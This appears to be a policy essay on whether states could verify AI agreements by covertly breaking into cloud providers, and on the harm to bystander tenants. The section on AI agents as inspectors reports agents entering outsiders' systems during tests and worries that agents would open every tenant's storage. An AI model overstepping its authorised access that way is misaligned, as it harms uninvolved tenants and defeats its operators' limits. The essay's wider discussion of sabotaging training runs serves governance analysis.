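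If AI computing were concentrated in fewer buildings, invited inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and good inspections might leave states little reason to break in. If a state broke in anyway, because it distrusted the inspectors or wanted a second source, each intrusion could expose tenants from more third states than it would today.

### Why a provider cannot rule out sabotage

Suppose a cloud provider's security team finds an intruder in the scheduling system. The intruder has listed the largest training runs, the chips each one uses and when each one saves its progress. An inspector would need much of this information to measure a run, but it would also help a saboteur ruin one.

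The best-known proposal for AI deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), links espionage to sabotage. States would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expected rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that escalate from espionage, which tells a state what to target, to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies come next, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities.

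Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, wrote that national security agencies are supposed to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. These papers give a cloud provider good reason to think that an intruder who is only observing may be preparing to do damage later.

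CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* argues that a state may break into a rival's network for defensive reasons, to learn what attacks to prepare for. The provider might therefore be unable to tell from its logs whether an intruder came to inspect, to sabotage or to prepare a defense, because all three might leave similar traces.

Covert sabotage is also hard to recognise afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs vary unpredictably even without faults, which gives an attacker cover. After removing an intruder, a developer could not easily tell whether a disappointing model was the result of tampering or bad luck. It might return to an earlier saved copy or start again. Repeating a month's work on 10,000 chips, at an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, would cost

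10,000 × 720 × $2 = $14.4 million

The intrusion would also burden other tenants and, as with SolarWinds, the burden would depend more on what the intruder could have done than on what it did. If the provider had to assume the worst, it might replace login keys across a region and suspend parts of the control plane while it investigated. Customers could be unable to start new machines, even though the intruder had only read records and had no interest in those customers.

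Baker and colleagues saw a related danger in chips that could both verify and enforce an agreement. They recommended caution, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A state that had secretly taken over a cloud's control plane might be able to use the same access to read records and stop machines, without needing anyone else's approval.

MAIM's supporters want to reduce these risks by having states clarify what each step on the ladder means and accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on espionage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the tension comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right, and a government that received a clear explanation might well respond more calmly. But a provider's staff would have to act on what they found in the logs, probably before any diplomat had made contact, and they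 could not use those logs to confirm a promise that the intruder would only observe.

The measures proposed to limit collateral damage are better suited to attacks on separate buildings than to intrusions into shared clouds. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that coordination will help states avoid attacking data centres that only run AI services for consumers, but the same data centre may contain both those services and a forbidden training run. They also suggest building AI data centres far from cities, which would protect city residents from a missile strike but would not protect a bank on another continent whose systems run in the data centre.

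A mistake could have consequences well beyond the cloud's customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the escalation that sabotage would cause as dangerous but manageable in theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that states have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believe advanced AI would let a rival dominate them. A government that believed this might see a verifying intrusion as the start of an attack.

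### AI agents as inspectors

Examining the files of 41 tenants quickly and quietly would be a lot of work for a human team. An intelligence agency might use AI agents instead, as Storm-0940 did when it tried more than 2,250 tenants in October 2026. Whether a verifying intrusion stayed within its limits would then depend partly on how well the agents followed them.

There is reason to doubt that they would. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported on AI agents that had entered outsiders' systems during a test. Anthropic reported similar incidents in September.

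An intelligence agency might set firmer limits than a tester does and supervise its agents more closely, but their job would also be harder. A properly isolated test contains nothing that belongs to outsiders, whereas an agent in a cloud's control plane could have working access to every tenant while under orders to examine only a few. If it didn't find the violator among the 41 flagged tenants, the obvious next step would be to open the storage of the other 1,959.

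## Limits on intrusion and less harmful ways to check

Governments could try to limit the harm from intrusions made for verification by agreeing on how their agencies behave inside other people's systems. In 2021, Adams and colleagues drew up rules for espionage in general after comparing the SolarWinds and Exchange Server campaigns. They preferred detailed technical rules to broad bans, arguing that a ban on all intrusions through software suppliers would be ambiguous and impossible to enforce, and that rivals would have no reason to believe the United States would keep to it.

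### Six rules for careful spying

| Rule | Harm it would have prevented | Harm it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Test tools before use | Little, since the harm in these campaigns came from tools that worked | Nearly all of it |
| Choose targets individually | Most of the break-ins at small organisations in the Exchange Server campaign | SolarWinds customers' clean-up costs, and the exposure of nearly every Exchange Online account |
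| Avoid sensitive devices as stepping stones | Any use of essential services' equipment as a route to somebody else | Salt Typhoon's use of ordinary firms' routers |
| Constrain automation | The uncontrolled spread of NotPetya | Mass access through an update that customers install themselves |
| Keep others out of back doors | Other hackers' use of the Exchange web shells | Criminals' use of the same flaws on unpatched servers |
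| Supervise operators | Contractors' freedom to pick victims in the Exchange Server and Salt Typhoon campaigns | Mass collection that a government orders, such as the NSA's tap on Google's and Yahoo's cables |

Testing would matter more in a cloud than it did in these campaigns. Adams and colleagues want agencies to rehearse on cyber ranges, which imitate real networks, and to check their malware for flaws that others could exploit. But an outsider is unlikely to have an accurate copy of a large provider's control plane, and even Google's engineers did not foresee the June 2025 outage.

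The rule on stepping stones concerns devices that hackers pass through on the way to a target. Under the rule, spies may still use bystanders' devices but should choose them more carefully. Russian state hackers have gone through medical devices when, according to Adams and colleagues, they could easily have used something much less dangerous.

The rule on automation mainly concerns worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm should have fixed boundaries, a kill switch and a way to check where it is before it acts. An agency could apply the same idea to AI agents by having separate software block their access to every tenant outside an approved list that the agents could not change.

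On the public evidence, the group that read mail in Exchange Online in 2023 broke few of these rules. It chose its targets, spread no worm and left no back door that anyone has reported, but it could have opened almost any account. The danger to a cloud's other tenants depends largely on how much access intruders have, and the rules mostly govern how they use it.

*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, comes closer to dealing with that. It draws on 34 interviews with practitioners and researchers to define seven "red flags", signs that an operation is irresponsible and that the affected state should respond firmly. Most concern graver matters than espionage, such as injuries, election interference and preparation for war. But the flag for losing control covers supply-chain intrusions that compromise thousands of systems, and it includes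 the cost of cleaning them up. SolarWinds would qualify under that wording, although Interface's examples include the Exchange web shells but not SolarWinds.

Another red flag is placing hidden access in essential civilian systems to disrupt them later. Interface concedes that defenders often cannot tell whether disruption is the goal, and warns that the longer such access lasts, the more likely someone else is to find it. A verifier might therefore raise this flag, even if it acted carefully, by keeping a back door in a cloud used by hospitals and power companies to check for forbidden training every month.

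### Would anyone notice a broken promise?

A treaty could turn some of these ideas into obligations. Adams and colleagues thought that careless hacking is often easy to notice and that technical analysis can document less obvious recklessness, but they warned against judging a state by a single mistake. A careful agency that secretly broke its promises would be harder to catch, and how hard would depend on the promise.

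A ban on tampering with software updates would be the easiest to check, because the intruder sends the evidence to every customer. Investigators could find the back door in any copy of the tampered Orion update. But nobody discovered it for about nine months, and Russia still denies responsibility.

A ban on using keys that give access to every tenant would directly address the 2023 email intrusion. Violations would leave traces in the provider's logs, but a forged login looks genuine, and Microsoft took ten days to recognise one even after a customer alerted it. Providers could catch forgeries sooner by recording every login token they issue, as Google says it does where it can. The ban would also have to cover other ways to get the same access, such as an administrator's account or the Entra ID flaw, which needed no stolen key. The treaty could instead forbid any access that reaches tenants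 other than the suspect. That would protect bystanders much better, but it would rule out searching a whole cloud's usage records for an unknown violator.

Two governments cannot consent to an intrusion on a third's behalf, and excluding sites in third states would avoid this problem. A provider that found an intruder could probably establish which countries' machines the intruder had entered. But the intruder might not know in advance which countries it would reach, because clouds automatically copy data and settings between regions. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would also know which countries were excluded and could rent its chips in one of them, unless that country let inspectors in.

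Nobody outside the agency could check a promise to delete bystanders' data, because the copies would be on the agency's own computers. Invited inspectors are easier to hold to such a promise. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have them work under supervision, with a log of what they open, and would forbid them to take data out of the building. When an agency intrudes instead, cryptographic escrow could partly replace these controls. Scher and Thiergart describe it as a way for a party to commit to an encrypted record and reveal parts of it later. An agency could commit to a record of its operators' actions during the intrusion and open it if a dispute arose. This would show that nobody had rewritten the record afterwards, but not that the record was complete or that the agency had kept no other copies of the data.

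An agency could also promise to notify the provider and its tenants after each intrusion. If it stayed silent, nobody would know unless the provider discovered the intrusion independently, but then the breach would be obvious. Suppose a provider has a one-in-five chance of discovering any intrusion, and an agency carries out ten without giving notice. The chance that at least one comes to light is

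1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

The odds are invented, and the provider would still have to work out who the intruder was. But an agency that intruded regularly would take a real risk by staying silent. Even so, it would have a strong motive not to give notice, because doing so could reveal how it got in.

Compensation is easy to check once a state admits responsibility, because the tenants know whether they were paid. It might also be affordable. If each of a cloud's 2,000 tenants spent $6,000 on an investigation, as in the earlier estimate for SolarWinds, the total would be $12 million. Paying this would help the tenants but would hardly deter a government that feared a rival's secret AI project. The parties could avoid disputes over who broke in by paying into a common fund in advance, but the fund would then sometimes cover damage from other hackers' intrusions.

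### Housing AI chips apart

Some of the harm to bystanders could be avoided by changing where AI chips are housed rather than how spies behave. Scher and Thiergart recommend against co-location, which means housing AI chips in the same data centre as other computing. Separating the two would keep inspections and power cuts from affecting customers who do not use AI chips, and would make a building's total power use easier to interpret because no other heavy computing would be mixed in. They also recommend keeping AI chips out of sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see other secrets. They estimate that countries could make both changes within one or two years, assuming strong political will.

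Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a softer version, asking parties to "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers. They cite the START I nuclear treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But they acknowledge that operators often house the two kinds of hardware together and that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. Separation may also be unnecessary for a shutdown. Scher and Thiergart note that an operator could unplug only the AI chips and prove it on camera, for instance by showing the chips stacked on a table.

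Moving the chips does not separate the control plane. Suppose a provider has 2,000 tenants that rent AI chips and 50,000 that use only ordinary computing, all in one data centre with one login system:

| Arrangement | Tenants exposed to a power cut at the AI site | Tenants exposed to a stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| AI chips in their own building | 2,000 | 52,000 |
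| Separate login system as well | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A separate key for each AI tenant as well | 2,000 | 1 |

The new building protects ordinary customers from a shutdown, but not from a stolen key. A separate login system would protect them from a stolen key, and Microsoft's national clouds already provide this protection to some extent. However, many AI customers also use ordinary storage and databases, so they would have to manage two sets of accounts. Even if each tenant had its own key, an intruder who took over an administrator's account might reach all 2,000 tenants.

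### What the alternatives show, and whom they expose

| Method | What it can show | Whom it exposes | Does it need the host's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large data centres, and perhaps whether they are running | Neighbours whose buildings are in the picture | No |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Other customers of the power company | Usually |
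| Inspections | How many chips there are and, with access to code, what they are doing | Tenants in the building, with the host watching | Yes |
| On-site sensors | Signs of large-scale training | Tenants' activity levels but not their files | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and the purpose of a project | The whistleblower, with relatives and colleagues | No |
| Intrusion into the cloud | Usage records, files and customers' identities | Possibly every tenant | No |

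Satellites harm bystanders least but miss smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

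The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide a site might conceal even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. By the earlier calculation, a site with 1,000 H100s, about a tenth the size that satellites reliably find, could break the draft treaty's training limit in a month.

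Electricity records have much the same gap. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can have one too. A site with 100 chips uses no more power than a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A verifier searching for small sites would have to examine many innocent customers' records, as it would in a cloud. Those records might reveal when a factory runs its night shift, but not its designs or its customers' names.

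Inspectors can sometimes check compliance with an agreement without looking at anybody's work. Baker considered a hypothetical agreement under which states declare where their advanced AI chips are and may not keep many of them anywhere else. An inspector who found 1,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse would not need to know what they were computing. At declared sites, someone still has to check how the operator uses the chips.

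Sensors and cabling could do part of that job. One of the more promising ideas, in the view of Scher and Thiergart, is to divide chips into groups of perhaps 128 and allow only a slow connection between groups. Training a large model across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to the model repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, one full exchange takes

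at 400 gigabits a second: 1.6 trillion bits / 400 billion = 4 seconds

at 1 megabit a second: 1.6 trillion bits / 1 million = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

A thousand-word answer from a trained model is about 50,000 bits and would pass through the slow connection in a twentieth of a second. Inspectors could confirm the cabling with cameras and occasional visits, without reading any tenant's code. The limit would hamper services that produce images or video. It would not stop training that fits within one group, and training methods that exchange less data could get around it. Checking the cabling would still expose far less of tenants' work than opening their storage.

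Unlike cameras, whistleblowers can explain what a project is for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer them and their families asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a big secret project would probably need many people who could report it, though a small team would be easier to keep quiet. A false accusation could harm a company, but an inspection might clear the company without affecting other tenants.

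### Questions that require access from inside

None of the outside methods can show which model a training run will produce, what data it uses, whether twenty small jobs belong to one large run, or who ordered them. Finding out requires access to code, files or customer records, or information from someone who has seen them.

The access does not have to be secret. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors reading code on site, and a more private method called partial re-running. In partial re-running, a data centre that both sides trust repeats short pieces of a recorded training run to check whether the results match, and ideally releases only the outcome of that check. They thought such a data centre might take one to six years to set up. Inspectors could start reading code within one or two years, but with more risk to trade secrets.

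Intrusion gives the verifier access that the host has not prepared for, which could expose a false record or an undeclared project. Scher and Thiergart even mention stealing a rival's model to test what it can do. If the model were as dangerous as the verifier feared, the theft would give a second government a copy and make another theft more likely.

### The case for a last resort

A state could realistically refuse to admit inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. But every member of the treaty's executive council must agree to the call, and the council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

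Suppose a state refuses inspection, a whistleblower has described a forbidden training run, and satellite images are inconclusive. Other governments could accept the risk, impose sanctions on a state that might be innocent, or attack the site. A careful intrusion might answer the question with less harm than any of these, particularly if it cleared the state. The case for intrusion is much weaker for a commercial cloud than for a government's own data centre, because tenants who had no say in the state's refusal would suffer the consequences.

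Governments often have an alternative to intrusion when the target state has joined the agreement. The draft treaty requires operators to switch off AI chips when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, so a state that refused to let inspectors see a known site would have to close it. Other governments might be able to confirm the closure of a large site from its heat and power use, without entering any tenant's account. This does not work for a hidden site or for a state that never joined.

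Scher and colleagues explicitly include "cyber" capabilities in their definition of national technical means, and their draft agreement encourages parties to support one another's use of such means against states outside the agreement. The draft requires parties to act consistently with international law, which leaves the dispute over sovereignty unresolved. It does not require them to try other methods before intruding, and it contains no provision on a cloud's other tenants.

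The main objection is that intrusion weakens the security that the rest of an AI agreement depends on. Scher and Thiergart themselves rely on very strong security. To monitor how people use a powerful model, they would keep it in a few guarded data centres, so that nobody could run a stolen copy elsewhere. To track chips remotely, they would give each one a secret key that even its owner could not extract. A verifying agency that relied on intrusion would have reason to keep flaws in these systems secret. Other hackers could find the same flaws and steal the model, or a violator could use them to make a chip report a false location.

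Intrusion can also spoil evidence. If a foreign agency has had secret access to a provider's usage records, a state accused of a violation can say that the agency planted the incriminating entries, and the provider may be unable to disprove it.

Intelligence agencies already collect security flaws and will go on doing so whatever an agreement says, which makes a complete ban hard to believe in. But that does not justify giving intrusions legal protection. The draft treaty might do so, because it forbids parties to interfere with one another's national technical means. This raises the earlier problem of a provider that breaches an agreement by fixing a security hole. An agreement could avoid this by stating that repairing a flaw, replacing a key or expelling an intruder never counts as interference. Verifiers would then lose their access whenever a provider noticed them, as spies do now.
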